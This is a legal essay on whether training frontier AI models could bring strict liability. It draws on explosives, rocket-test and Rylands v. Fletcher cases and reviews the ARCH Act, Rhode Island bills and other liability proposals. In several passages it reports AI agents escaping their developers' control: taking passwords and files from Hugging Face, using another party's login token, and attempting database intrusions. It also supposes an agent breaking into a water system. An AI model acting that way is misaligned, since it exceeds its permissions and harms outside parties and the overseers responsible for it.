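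Courts can also depart from the usual rule. In 1985 Maryland's highest court made the manufacturers of cheap, easily concealed handguns strictly liable to people whom criminals shot with them. The court rejected the argument that the manufacturers were engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity and created a separate rule instead. The state legislature abolished that rule three years later.

### If everyone were careful

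Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if its risk remains when "all actors" take reasonable care. This makes claims about misuse very hard to win. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital and a patient dies, reasonable care by everyone, including the attacker, would have prevented the death. Blasting, by contrast, can send a stone through a roof even when the crew, the supplier and the neighbour have all taken reasonable care.

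An injured person could argue that crime is so predictable that the court should treat criminals as part of the surroundings, like bad weather. If millions of people can use a model, a few will certainly abuse it. But this is equally true of guns, and that was known when the Third Restatement's comment on gun sales was written. Suing in a state that uses the older test would not help much. That test does not mention "all actors", but the courts in *Burkett* and *Indiana Harbor Belt* reached their results under it. Some cases about thieves and stored explosives are more favourable to the injured person, though the defendants held liable in them were storing the explosives, not making them.

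Some risk remains even when everyone is careful. A doctor might follow a model's plausible but mistaken diagnosis, and the patient might die. But this risk resembles the risk from an ordinary textbook or medical device, and a court is unlikely to call it highly significant.

Weil and Henson would address part of this difficulty by limiting strict liability to especially dangerous capabilities or uses. Ramakrishnan agrees that designing new pathogens is in a different class from sending emails efficiently, even though efficient email can help someone spread malware, but he thinks the cases in between are hard to classify. A model that can attack infrastructure by itself is clearly dangerous, but finding flaws in sophisticated code is used in both attack and defence, and finding flaws in simple code is a routine skill. Training makes classification harder because one run gives a model all these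 abilities. The judge would have to call the whole run abnormally dangerous because of a few of them.

### Harm that no user intended

The gun cases are much less useful to a developer when nobody misused the model. For example, an agent doing a harmless task for a customer might break into a water company's control system and change the chemical dosing, making people ill. If the customer and the water company both took reasonable care, the remaining question is whether care by the developer could have prevented the harm.

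In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders. The comparison with blasting is closest here. If developers do not know how to make an agent reliably stay within its instructions, careful testing may reduce harm to outsiders without ending it.

Ramakrishnan would keep these cases under negligence law. He regards a clear malfunction as strong evidence that the developer either missed a precaution or released the model despite knowing of a serious risk, so he would let a jury infer negligence without further proof. If he is right about most malfunctions, reasonable care would have prevented them, so they are not evidence of abnormal danger.

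A developer would find it awkward to defend against negligence and strict liability claims at once. To defeat the negligence claim, it would try to show that it took every reasonable precaution, but the more convincingly it did so, the better the evidence that reasonable precautions are not enough to prevent such accidents. Its safest course would be to argue that these accidents are too rare or too minor for the risk to be "highly significant". That argument is fairly strong today because the known escapes have caused limited damage, but one serious accident could change that.

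A plaintiff who got this far would still have to connect the danger to training. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which presents Weil's proposal to general readers, compares frontier AI development with keeping wild animals as well as with blasting. Wild animals have their own strict liability rule. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its keeper has to pay, however good the cage was. For an AI agent that escapes control, a wild animal is a better comparison than a gun, because the harm comes from the animal's own behaviour. But a breeder who has sold the tiger is no longer its keeper. By analogy, the company running the agent should pay, which may not be the company that trained it.

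During a training run, the company that makes the model is almost always the one using it. If an agent injures someone while its developer is still training it, training is the activity that does the harm, much as the test firing was in the Lockheed case. The cases about makers and sellers then don't apply, because the developer hasn't handed the model to anyone else. A claim about training is most likely to succeed under existing doctrine in this situation, although it would cover only a small share of the harm that worries people.

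### The limit to physical harm

Even if courts found training abnormally dangerous, many victims would have no claim. The Second Restatement's rule covers harm to people, land and belongings. The Third Restatement's covers "physical harm", meaning bodily injury or damage to land, buildings and other tangible property. Henson accepts a similar limit in her own proposal.

Most of the known incidents involving AI agents fall outside strict liability for physical harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote-count data. By their account, none of these injured anyone or damaged a physical object. OpenAI's agents also caused no such harm when they took passwords and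 files from Hugging Face.

Damage to data is a harder case. If an agent wipes a company's servers, the machines may be intact but useless until someone reinstalls everything. Courts have disagreed about similar losses in insurance disputes. In 2000 a federal judge in Arizona found "physical damage" when a power failure erased the programming in a distributor's computers. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property, in a case about an AOL program that had allegedly disrupted customers' computers. Both decisions interpreted insurance policies, so neither settles what the Restatements cover, but they show that a developer would have a respectable argument that strict liability doesn't extend to lost data.

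Some scholars think it is sensible to limit strict liability to physical harm. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that manufacturers and deployers should be strictly liable for physical injuries from AI, but not for losses from bad financial advice. His rule would apply to the use of AI systems generally and would not require showing that training one is abnormally dangerous.

The limit also affects whether training qualifies as abnormally dangerous. Because the Third Restatement counts only the risk of physical harm, a long record of data breaches would not by itself prove that it does. The injured person would need evidence that similar intrusions could plausibly hurt people, for example by reaching a power grid or a hospital, where an agent could injure patients by shutting down their ventilators.

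## How far the comparison with stored explosives holds

Courts have held companies liable for explosions of stored dynamite. These decisions are the closest precedent for making an AI developer liable before anyone uses its model. In one case, the companies had to pay even though thieves had caused the explosion on purpose. But the decisions support a rule about keeping a dangerous model better than a rule about training one, and they may not support liability when a thief takes the dangerous thing and uses it elsewhere.

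### From blasting to storage

In February 1928 the Sherman Power Construction Company was blasting for a hydroelectric project at Bellows Falls, Vermont. It warmed its dynamite in a hut before use. One morning the hut exploded while workers were fetching dynamite, and three of them died. The explosion threw Delia Exner out of bed at home about 935 feet away, injured her and badly damaged the house.

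Nobody proved that the company had been careless. A deputy fire marshal had approved the hut and the amount of dynamite in it. The company's president testified that any site close enough to the work would have been near somebody's home, and that storing the dynamite farther away would have meant carrying it through the town more often. The trial judge had relied on a Vermont statute that set a fifty-pound limit on dynamite kept within fifty rods (825 feet) of another person's inhabited building. The Exners lived just outside that distance, so the appeals court decided the statute did not protect them.

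In *Exner v. Sherman Power Const. Co.* (1931), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the plaintiffs, holding that a company storing dynamite where it endangers other people is "an insurer" and must pay for the damage. American courts already imposed strict liability for blasting, and the judges saw no reason to treat an explosion differently because the dynamite was still in storage. They accepted that blasting is more likely to do damage, but borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's point that a small chance of a great danger can matter as much as a larger chance of a lesser one. They also thought the business should bear the loss, rather than a neighbour whose only connection with the explosion was being hurt by it.

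The judges relied on general common law, as federal courts could at the time, rather than on Vermont decisions. Federal courts lost most of that freedom in 1938, so the case now matters only where state courts choose to follow it. Many have, but some states treat storage more leniently. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability* (NMOneSource, 1991), makes people who use explosives strictly liable. It leaves manufacture, storage and transport to negligence and nuisance, the law on interference with land. An AI developer sued in New Mexico would cite this instruction, because manufacture and storage are the parts of the explosives business that most resemble training a model and keeping its weights.

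### Thieves at the magazine

On December 7, 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine north of Anchorage, Alaska. The nearest building not used for storing explosives was 3,820 feet away, but the explosion damaged some buildings more than two miles away. Four young men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide their theft of explosives from the site a day or two earlier. The resulting lawsuit was against the chemical company du Pont, which leased the magazine, and Yukon Equipment, which operated it.

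In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held both companies strictly liable. They had argued that the federal government had set the land aside for storing explosives, that the magazine's location apparently complied with federal regulations, and that the community needed a supply of explosives nearby. The court thought the storage would probably be abnormally dangerous under the Second Restatement's six factors, but it refused to apply those factors to explosives because weighing the degree of risk and the suitability of the site seemed too much like asking whether the companies had been negligent. One judge agreed with the result but would have used the factors.

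The companies also argued that the thieves' crime was a superseding cause. The court applied its test from negligence cases, under which a later act ends the defendant's liability only if, in hindsight, it seems "highly extraordinary" that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. The companies knew that people had broken into their magazines at least six times before, and the court did not think it especially unusual for thieves to destroy a building to hide their theft.

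The court also reasoned that storing explosives is dangerous because they may blow up where they are stored, which is what happened. When the harm is of that kind, the victims do not have to show that the companies could have foreseen exactly how it would happen, so this reason did not depend on the earlier break-ins.

### A bomb 300 miles away

In the other leading case on theft, an 18-year-old blaster's helper at a quarry in Monroe, Washington, travelled across the state to the dormitory of a young woman he had dated in high school, who had refused to leave Washington State University and come home. He carried a satchel and said he had fifty pounds of dynamite, which he had apparently stolen from the quarry company. It exploded as campus police tried to disarm him, killing him and seriously injuring two officers. The university sued the company for about $200,000 in property damage.

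In *Washington State University v. Industrial Rock Products, Inc* (1984), the Court of Appeals of Washington rejected the strict liability claim because the damage was outside the scope of the risk. Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. The court quoted an example from the Second Restatement in which the wall of a dynamite magazine falls on a passer-by. The owner is liable only for negligence, because falling walls are not what makes storing dynamite unusually dangerous.

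The court considered the quarry's storage and blasting abnormally dangerous because an explosion might hurt people or damage property within range. It decided that a bombing 300 miles away was a different kind of harm, even though it was also an explosion.

Superseding cause concerns how the harm came about, while scope of the risk concerns what kind of harm it was. In Anchorage, criminals caused the explosion, but it was still an explosion at the magazine. The Washington judges cited the Alaska decision with approval and would probably have held the quarry company strictly liable if the young man had blown up its magazine. The Alaska judges described the danger as an explosion "at the storage site", so they might well have decided the dormitory case as the Washington judges did.

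The Washington court may have defined the risk too narrowly. State law required companies to guard explosives closely against unauthorized use, which suggests that legislators saw theft as one of the dangers of storing them. The best answer to this objection is that locks and staff checks can prevent most thefts, so negligence law can deal with owners who fail to take these precautions. The university had the chance to prove negligence at trial, where the judge told the jury that the company owed the "highest degree of care", but the jury found no negligence that had caused the damage, so the university recovered nothing.

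### What corresponds to the magazine

The servers that hold an AI model's finished weights correspond to the magazine where explosives are kept. Storing the weights is a separate activity from training, which is more like manufacturing the explosives. The Second Circuit relied partly on an 1899 Ohio case in which a company was held strictly liable after nitroglycerine it had made and stored exploded. That case gives some support for holding the maker strictly liable, but only when its own stock explodes and causes harm. This limit is consistent with later decisions that refused to hold makers of guns and chemicals strictly liable for what other people did with them.

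The table assumes that a court has already found it abnormally dangerous to make or keep a frontier model, which no court has done.

| Explosives | AI counterpart | Likely result if a court follows these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamite explodes while workers are fetching it | An agent harms outsiders while its developer is training, testing or using it | Strict liability, at least for physical harm |
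| Thieves blow up the magazine | An intruder takes over a model on the developer's own servers and uses it to attack others | Strict liability is arguable |
| A thief sets off stolen dynamite 300 miles away | A thief copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere | Probably negligence only |
| A customer misuses dynamite it has bought | A customer misuses a released model | The storage cases do not apply |

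The third row is less certain than it looks. The Washington court could limit strict liability to people near the quarry because dynamite endangers people nearby, which weights on a server do not. If a court found that keeping weights was abnormally dangerous, it would probably be because someone might use them against people far away. An attack with stolen weights would then be the kind of harm that made the activity abnormally dangerous, so the scope-of-risk rule would not protect the developer.

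But the victim can use this argument only after persuading a judge that keeping the weights is abnormally dangerous, even though the harm depends on a crime. That is probably harder than meeting the rule on scope of the risk.

A legislature could avoid the problem by making developers liable for harm done with stolen weights. According to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, has recommended strict liability for the malicious use of stolen systems and of weights that developers post publicly. Strict liability for stolen systems would reverse the result of the dormitory case. Extending it to publicly posted weights goes further than any of the explosives cases, because the developer has chosen to give the weights away.

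### Custody and intruders

Stored explosives and frontier models are most alike in who controls access to them. Only the company running an explosives magazine can lock it, and a developer that keeps its model weights private similarly controls who can reach them. In both cases, the people at risk can do very little to protect themselves.

Theft is also foreseeable for both explosives and model weights. Frontier weights are valuable enough that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them, so a developer could hardly call an attempted theft extraordinary. A developer that had never had a break-in would have a better argument than the Anchorage companies did, but the Alaska court's second reason would still count against it if the intruder used the model on the developer's own servers.

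A cloud company that stores a developer's weights might also be liable, since both the company that leased the Anchorage magazine and the one that operated it had to pay. The Second Circuit had earlier refused to hold a railway liable when a car of dynamite exploded in its New Jersey freight yard, mainly because the law required railways to carry such freight. Cloud companies can generally choose their customers, so this exception would probably not protect them.

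### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that weights are harmless at rest. The first Restatement, from 1938, treated storing explosives as ultrahazardous because no amount of care could make it reasonably certain that they would not explode. Lightning or a worker's small mistake might set them off. A file of weights on a disk does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips and runs it. The main danger of storing it is theft, which good security can do a lot to prevent. This difference seriously weakens the argument for strict liability for storing weights, but not for running a model.

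Weights can also be copied. Stolen dynamite can be used only once, and its owner can count what is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. The thief can give copies to any number of people, and the developer has no reliable way to get them back. A single security lapse could therefore do far more harm than the theft of a few cases of dynamite, which is a reason to want developers to be especially careful. Copying also makes the possible losses much harder for an insurer to estimate than the damage 80,000 pounds of explosives could do, which an insurer can work out roughly.

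Distance also gives less protection from AI than from explosives. The Supreme Court of Alaska pointed out that strict liability still encourages companies to store explosives in safe places, because an explosion there does less damage. Moving a data centre to the desert would not protect the victims of a cyberattack. The nearest equivalent is to cut the computers off from the internet, which limits what an AI agent can reach and makes the model's weights harder to steal. Strict liability could encourage companies to do this too.

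Vermont's fifty-pound limit on stored dynamite only loosely resembles a compute threshold, because the weight of dynamite is a fairly direct measure of the damage it could do, while training compute measures what went into a model. The Second Circuit also did not make liability depend on the limit. A company could break the statute by exceeding it, but the common law required the company to pay people whom the statute did not protect.

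The companies in these cases did not mean to let strangers have their explosives, whereas most AI developers build models for other people to use. Once a customer has access on the developer's own terms, the comparison with a broken lock no longer works, and the victim faces the cases about makers and sellers, which are less favourable.

### Rocket-motor tests

A better comparison for the training run itself is the California Court of Appeal's *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Company* (1967), in which a test did the damage directly. In May 1962 Lockheed fired a solid-fuel rocket motor 120 inches across, the largest of its kind anyone had tested, while holding it in place on a test stand. According to Lexplug's summary, *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Co*, the motor ran for 132 seconds about 7,800 feet from land the Smiths owned and were turning into a boys' camp. They felt a strong vibration,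 and 80 minutes after the test their well water turned muddy. An inspection found that the well's casing had sheared 95 feet down. Lockheed drilled them a new well, but its water was not fit to drink.

The trial judge ended the case after hearing the Smiths' evidence, mainly because he thought they had not proved negligence or shown that the test had damaged the well. The appeals court held that the test was ultrahazardous, so the Smiths did not have to prove negligence. It followed *Berg v. Reaction Motors Div* (1962), a Supreme Court of New Jersey case about an engine for the X-15 supersonic aircraft. Lockheed was working for the US government, but the court refused to let it share the government's immunity.

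The California judges gave weight to the motor's record size, which helped show that such tests were uncommon. This is probably the closest these cases come to a compute threshold, since a frontier training run is also much larger than most. But a motor that set a size record in 1962 might be routine a few years later.

The court also noted that Lockheed had bought about 9,100 acres for its work and had told the Smiths that it needed their land before it could test. The judges took this as evidence that Lockheed knew some risk would remain even if it took care. A plaintiff could similarly point to an AI developer's isolated test environments and published safety framework. This would be unfortunate if it made developers reluctant to take precautions or write them down. The argument would be weaker where a statute requires the precautions, since a developer may be following the law without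 agreeing that the danger is serious.

The Lockheed decision fits only harm that a model does during training or testing. The company was liable for firing the motor, and the decision would not have made it pay if a rocket with the same kind of motor had crashed years later. Even during training the comparison is imperfect, because a large motor always shakes the ground, while most training runs do not affect outsiders at all. The agent that used somebody else's login token in May 2026 did so during an OpenAI training run, so the timing fits the comparison, but the agent caused no known physical damage.

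### The English requirement of escape

The English rule from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, decided by the House of Lords in 1868, seems better suited to an AI system getting out of control. Water from John Rylands's mill reservoir had flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The judges held that someone who collects something dangerous on his land "must keep it in at his peril", and has to pay for the natural consequences if it escapes. American courts were divided about the case, but it helped inspire the Restatement's broader rule on abnormally dangerous activities.

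In *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd*, the House of Lords limited the rule. In 1942 a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured Mrs Read, a government inspector. She did not claim that the company had been negligent, and she lost because nothing had escaped from the factory. Under the rule, a dangerous thing escapes only when it leaves a place that the defendant occupies or controls.

Theft of a model's weights is an escape in the ordinary sense, and the English test for danger fits it fairly well. In *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Bingham said in the House of Lords that the thing must pose an exceptionally high risk if it escapes, however unlikely an escape may be. Under this test, a developer could not avoid strict liability just by showing that its security was excellent.

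But the exceptions would defeat most claims. The defendant is generally not liable if a stranger caused the escape, so a developer could blame the thief. This is nearly the opposite of the Anchorage decision. Lord Hoffmann, another of the judges in the 2003 case, observed that a serious attempt to make businesses pay for the risks they create would not leave the victim to sue a vandal, but he accepted that the exception was well established. The rule also protects only interests in land, so a patient injured by an attack on a hospital could not use it. The lawyers in the 2003 case could not find any reported claim that had succeeded under the rule since the Second World War.

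If an agent gets out without a thief's help, the exception for acts of strangers doesn't apply, but the agent may not have "escaped" in the legal sense. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents sent commands from OpenAI's systems to other companies' servers. A judge could call that an escape from OpenAI's control, but only by extending a rule about water and chemicals leaving someone's land.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also compares agents that escape their developers' control with chemicals that get into waterways or the air. It uses the comparison to argue for new criminal offences, under which UK developers could be guilty without fault if their agents cause risks to society as a whole. It argues that people can still use prompts to bypass models' safeguards after more than twenty years of research on such attacks, and that strict liability would make developers do more to protect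 the public. It also acknowledges that researchers are already trying to solve the problem. This objection is important because the threat of punishment can only help if developers could do more than they do now, for example by delaying a release.

English statutes on pollution show that Parliament can impose stricter duties than the judges have. Under the Water Resources Act 1991, a company can be guilty of polluting a river even if a stranger caused the spill, unless the stranger's act was exceptional. In *Transco*, Lord Bingham agreed with an earlier judge that Parliament, rather than the courts, should generally impose strict liability for high-risk operations. A statute can identify the activities it covers and set precise criteria, so that businesses know in advance what they could be liable for. For AI, it could specify whether the developer has to pay for harm done with stolen weights,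 which the explosives cases leave in doubt.

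## How bills and proposals tie strict liability to training

A legislature can declare training abnormally dangerous without a court having to find that it resembles blasting. It can also make developers pay for certain harms without using that label. Most proposals so far do not make training the act that triggers liability. They refer to training, or the compute it uses, for a narrower purpose, such as identifying which companies victims can sue or which developers are exempt from the stricter rule.

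Interest in these proposals grew after the escapes of summer 2026. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that support was growing, but warned that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source AI.

### The ARCH Act

The bill that comes closest to treating training as the dangerous activity is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, and it published the text in July 2026 as a model for state legislatures. The bill declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model by a frontier developer to be abnormally dangerous under the state's common law. It then makes the developer strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

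- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so the bill is broader than its name suggests. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might cause a hundred deaths a year through bad medical advice, and its developer would be strictly liable even without an event that most people would call a catastrophe. But if a single attack kills 99 people and does none of the other listed harm, their families still have to prove negligence or a defect. Someone whose relative dies early in the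 year may not know for months which rule applies.

The common law has no such minimum, so a blasting company has to pay even for one broken window. But the bill's third category is wider than the common law in one way, because it covers disruption even without physical damage. If a model shut down a region's power grid for a day, that would probably qualify, but the known incidents of 2026 would not. Hugging Face, for example, would have no claim under the ARCH Act, though it could still sue for negligence because the bill preserves claims under other law.

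The bill may also affect smaller claims. It declares the activity abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", without limiting this to catastrophes. A person with an ordinary injury could therefore argue that the common law's own strict liability now applies to training. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, describes frontier development as ultrahazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm, so the institute clearly does not intend this result. But a court would start from the statute, and a legislature that wants the narrower rule should write it into the text.

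The Act's mention of training adds little to the developer's liability for catastrophes, because the subsection imposing that liability covers all catastrophic harm "caused by a frontier AI model" and does not mention the stage at which the harm occurs. It therefore seems to cover a model that escapes during a test. A developer could argue that because the Act joins development, training and release with "and", they form a single activity, and a model it never released falls outside the Act. That argument would probably fail, but using "or" would have prevented it.

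The bill is less clear about crimes committed by third parties. It rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, and the institute's summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example of the harm the bill is intended to cover. But the bill does not abolish the defence of superseding cause, which a developer could still raise after a terrorist attack or an attack using stolen weights. Because the bill is meant for catastrophes, it should state whether that defence applies in such cases.

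### Where the ARCH Act puts 10^26

The bill's compute threshold is part of its definition of a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a person that has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The 10^26 figure is in square brackets, so each state can choose its own. The bill defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two domains, such as language and planning, and can cause harm on the scale of the four categories.

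Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and later trains a much smaller one, with 10^25 FLOP, that is very good at biology and programming. If terrorists use the smaller model to kill hundreds of people, the Act covers the company, because the definition doesn't require the harmful model to have come from the large run. The definition also has no time limit, and an abandoned run would count.

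Another company that has never used more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a training run would not be a frontier developer, even if its model had the same abilities. The victims of an identical attack using that model would have to rely on existing law.

The capability test would do little to distinguish these cases in court, because a general-purpose model that has caused a catastrophe was plainly capable of causing one. Whether the Act applied would then depend on the defendant's history of training runs.

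The gap is smaller if the second company started from a large developer's model. The bill makes all frontier developers in a "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes whoever made a base model that was later fine-tuned or distilled (used to train a new model that imitates it). A large developer might therefore have to pay for harm caused by a model that a rival distilled from its own without permission, unless a court found the connection too remote.

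The institute's summary instead applies the threshold to each model, covering models "trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs". Under that version, the small biology model would fall outside the Act even though a large company trained it. Legislators who read only the summary could vote on the bill with the wrong idea of which models it covers.

Applying the threshold to the developer prevents a large company from avoiding liability by moving dangerous capabilities into a smaller model. But it fits badly with the claim that training is the dangerous activity, because the danger of training a model does not depend on what the company trained before. Applying the threshold to the model fits that claim better but makes liability easier to avoid. A legislature could cover a model if either the model or its developer had crossed the threshold, but this would still miss the company that stayed at 9 ×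 10^25 operations. To cover that company, the legislature would have to rely on capability alone, and the company might then not know before an accident whether the Act applied to it. The legislature would also have to decide how to count compute, which the bill leaves open.

The bill addresses two ways of avoiding a rule about training. Its definition of a developer includes parent and sister companies that have day-to-day authority over the development, training, evaluation or release of models, so a company that directs the work could not leave the liability with a shell subsidiary. The bill also applies when the harm reaches the state or one of its residents, or when people there can use the model, even if the model was trained in another state.

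### Open weights and exemptions

The ARCH Act makes a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights, or from any model derived from them, for five years after release. This clearly covers copies the developer does not control, whereas Porcaro's rule about hosts and users appears not to cover the developer in that situation.

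The bill leaves liability after five years unclear. Its general rule covers all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model and has no time limit, so a victim in the sixth year would rely on that rule. The developer would answer that the specific provision on open weights replaces the general one. Courts often prefer the specific provision, and the five-year limit would have little purpose if the general rule still applied afterward.

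The Act exempts independent companies that deploy, host, resell or build on a model, as well as cloud providers, suppliers of data and tools, universities and ordinary users. They remain liable under other law. The Act voids contracts that make anyone other than a frontier developer cover such a developer's liability, and terms that force victims into arbitration. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit for harm to critical infrastructure. The Act does not cap damages or require insurance.

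The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and list factors for deciding whether a model is defective. Training would then be the manufacturing stage, but a victim would sue over a flaw in the resulting model. This is a less radical change to the law, and it would remove the doubt about whether software is a product. But a victim would have to show what was wrong with the model, which would bring back much of the argument over evidence that the ARCH Act avoids.

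### Rhode Island's 2025 bills

Rhode Island legislators have used training mainly to identify who is liable. Representatives Carson, Spears and Cotter introduced H 5224 in January 2025, and S 0358 is its Senate companion. The House bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It defines a developer as whoever performs the initial training of such a model, and would make the developer liable for certain injuries "regardless of the degree of care" it exercised.

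The conditions for payment are quite different from those for blasting. The injured person must be someone other than the model's user. The model must have done something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human had done it. The user and any company that modified the model must have neither intended that conduct nor been reasonably able to anticipate it.

For example, if a customer asks an agent to collect some data and the agent breaks into a water company's control system and damages its pumps, the developer would have to pay, because a person who did this would be committing a crime and the customer neither wanted nor expected it. The strict liability rule would not apply if the customer had asked for the attack. The bill therefore leaves out deliberate misuse, which is much of what the ARCH Act is meant to cover.

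The rule is more like an employer's liability than liability for explosives. A delivery company has to pay if its driver negligently injures someone on the job, however carefully it chose and trained the driver. Similarly, a developer's liability under the bill depends on how the model behaved, however careful the developer was. Because nobody has to show that training is dangerous, the rule is a smaller legal change than declaring a new ultrahazardous activity, and it avoids the objection that most training runs hurt no one.

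Crimes and intentional torts often require a particular state of mind. The bill presumes that the model had the state of mind a person acting the same way would have had, unless the evidence persuades the judge or jury otherwise. The bill does not cover defamation claims.

A developer can avoid liability under the bill by showing that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a person. For example, the developer pays nothing if a model misses a tumour that a competent radiologist would also have missed. These defences overlap with what the injured person already has to prove, because conduct that meets the human standard would rarely be negligent.

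The bill applies awkwardly to the Hugging Face breach. The agents' conduct would have been criminal in a person, but OpenAI was both the developer and the user. If OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated the break-in, the bill's strict liability would not apply. Hugging Face would then have to claim negligence, and the warning signs that made the break-in foreseeable would support that claim. This result is tolerable, but to escape strict liability the developer might argue that it should have foreseen the accident, which is usually the victim's argument. A later draft could avoid this by applying the exception only when the user is not the developer.

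The bill's rules on fine-tuning also leave a gap. Fine-tuning a covered model produces a new covered model if it takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. The result of smaller fine-tuning counts as a derivative of the original only if the work cost no more than $1 million. A version fine-tuned for $5 million meets neither definition, though a court might fit it into a catch-all for copies combined with other software. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, but a developer could exploit it.

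### The 2026 bill and its critics

In February 2026 Carson and three colleagues introduced a revised bill, H 8052. The bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), has no compute or cost threshold. It covers any AI system and defines a developer as anyone who performs the initial training, "either by training a model, or by fine-tuning an existing model". A hospital that fine-tunes a small model on its own records would be a developer, just as OpenAI would.

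The new bill is broader in two other respects. It lets users sue, as well as people who were not using the model. And a claim no longer fails because a user could anticipate the model's conduct; the user must have intended that conduct or been negligent. People can foresee a small risk and reasonably accept it, so this change would let more injured people recover damages.

But H 8052 would reduce developers' liability for systems that are already as careful as humans, because its two defences are "absolute" and also apply to claims under the common law and existing statutes. Suppose a driving system brakes as quickly as a careful human would but still hits a pedestrian, and a cheap extra sensor would have prevented the collision. Under current law, the pedestrian might claim that the design was defective. Under H 8052, the developer could defeat that claim by showing that the system drove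 as well as a careful person.

The effect of these defences is uncertain because they refer to a "covered model", a term left over from 2025 that the new bill never defines. A court would probably read the term to mean any AI system, since the defences would otherwise protect nobody.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed the bill, arguing that the original developer has little control over how others use its model, and that whoever controls a step in a model's development should be responsible for that step. It described the bill as covering only harm to non-users, but H 8052 had dropped that limit. Its argument about control is reasonable when a customer has changed the model or used it carelessly, but the bill already excludes injuries caused by a customer's negligence. When an agent does something nobody asked for or could have expected, the developer that trained it usually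 had more influence over its behaviour than the customer did.

TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology companies, had a better objection to the definition of a developer, telling the House Judiciary Committee that someone who openly released a model could be liable for injuries caused by versions that other people modified and deployed. Without a threshold, this liability extends to students and small research groups, which the 2025 bill would not have covered.

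TechNet also objected that strict liability typically applies to inherently dangerous activities, and that the bill attributes mental states to software. But employers are strictly liable for their employees' wrongs even in safe trades, and the presumption about mental states is a legal device for comparing a model's actions with a person's, which does not depend on whether models really have intentions. TechNet's objection that the human standard of care is vague for general-purpose models is stronger. The bill requires a standard only for the job the model was doing when it caused the injury, which narrows the problem, but some jobs, such as checking a million lines of code in an hour, have no human equivalent.

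Rhode Island has enacted none of these bills.

### Aguirre's safe harbour

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a broader regime in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. It would treat creating and operating highly capable, general and autonomous AI as abnormally dangerous. Those who train and operate such systems would be strictly, jointly and severally liable for the harm they do, with no minimum number of deaths required. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

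In this scheme, a model below a compute threshold qualifies for a safe harbour, where liability returns to the ordinary rules based on fault. Aguirre sets the threshold at no more than a tenth of the hard limits he wants governments to place on AI, which are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. He counts running as well as training because heavy computation after training can also make a system powerful. Other safe harbours would cover systems that are weak, narrow or passive, or that the developer can show to be safe.

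A safe harbour can change who has to prove the size of a training run. Under the ARCH Act, a victim has to show that the defendant crossed the 10^26 compute threshold. Under Aguirre's scheme, the developer has to claim the exemption and supply a credible estimate of its compute. Aguirre's rule is sensible even for a legislature that rejects the rest of his programme, because the developer has records that the victim usually lacks.

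The arrangement does not make compute a better measure of danger. A developer that trains an unusually dangerous model below the threshold would still return to fault-based liability, much like the company at 9 × 10^25 under the ARCH Act. A legislature could reduce the problem by withholding the safe harbour from models with specified dangerous abilities.

### Trout's nuclear model

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, uses nuclear power as a precedent and proposes making developers of frontier models strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be capped and exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else for such an event. Developers would have to carry insurance.

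The American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all of them contribute to a common fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit on liability. For the most serious accidents, operators give up defences based on fault. The operator's cover also extends to companies that built the reactor or supplied its parts.

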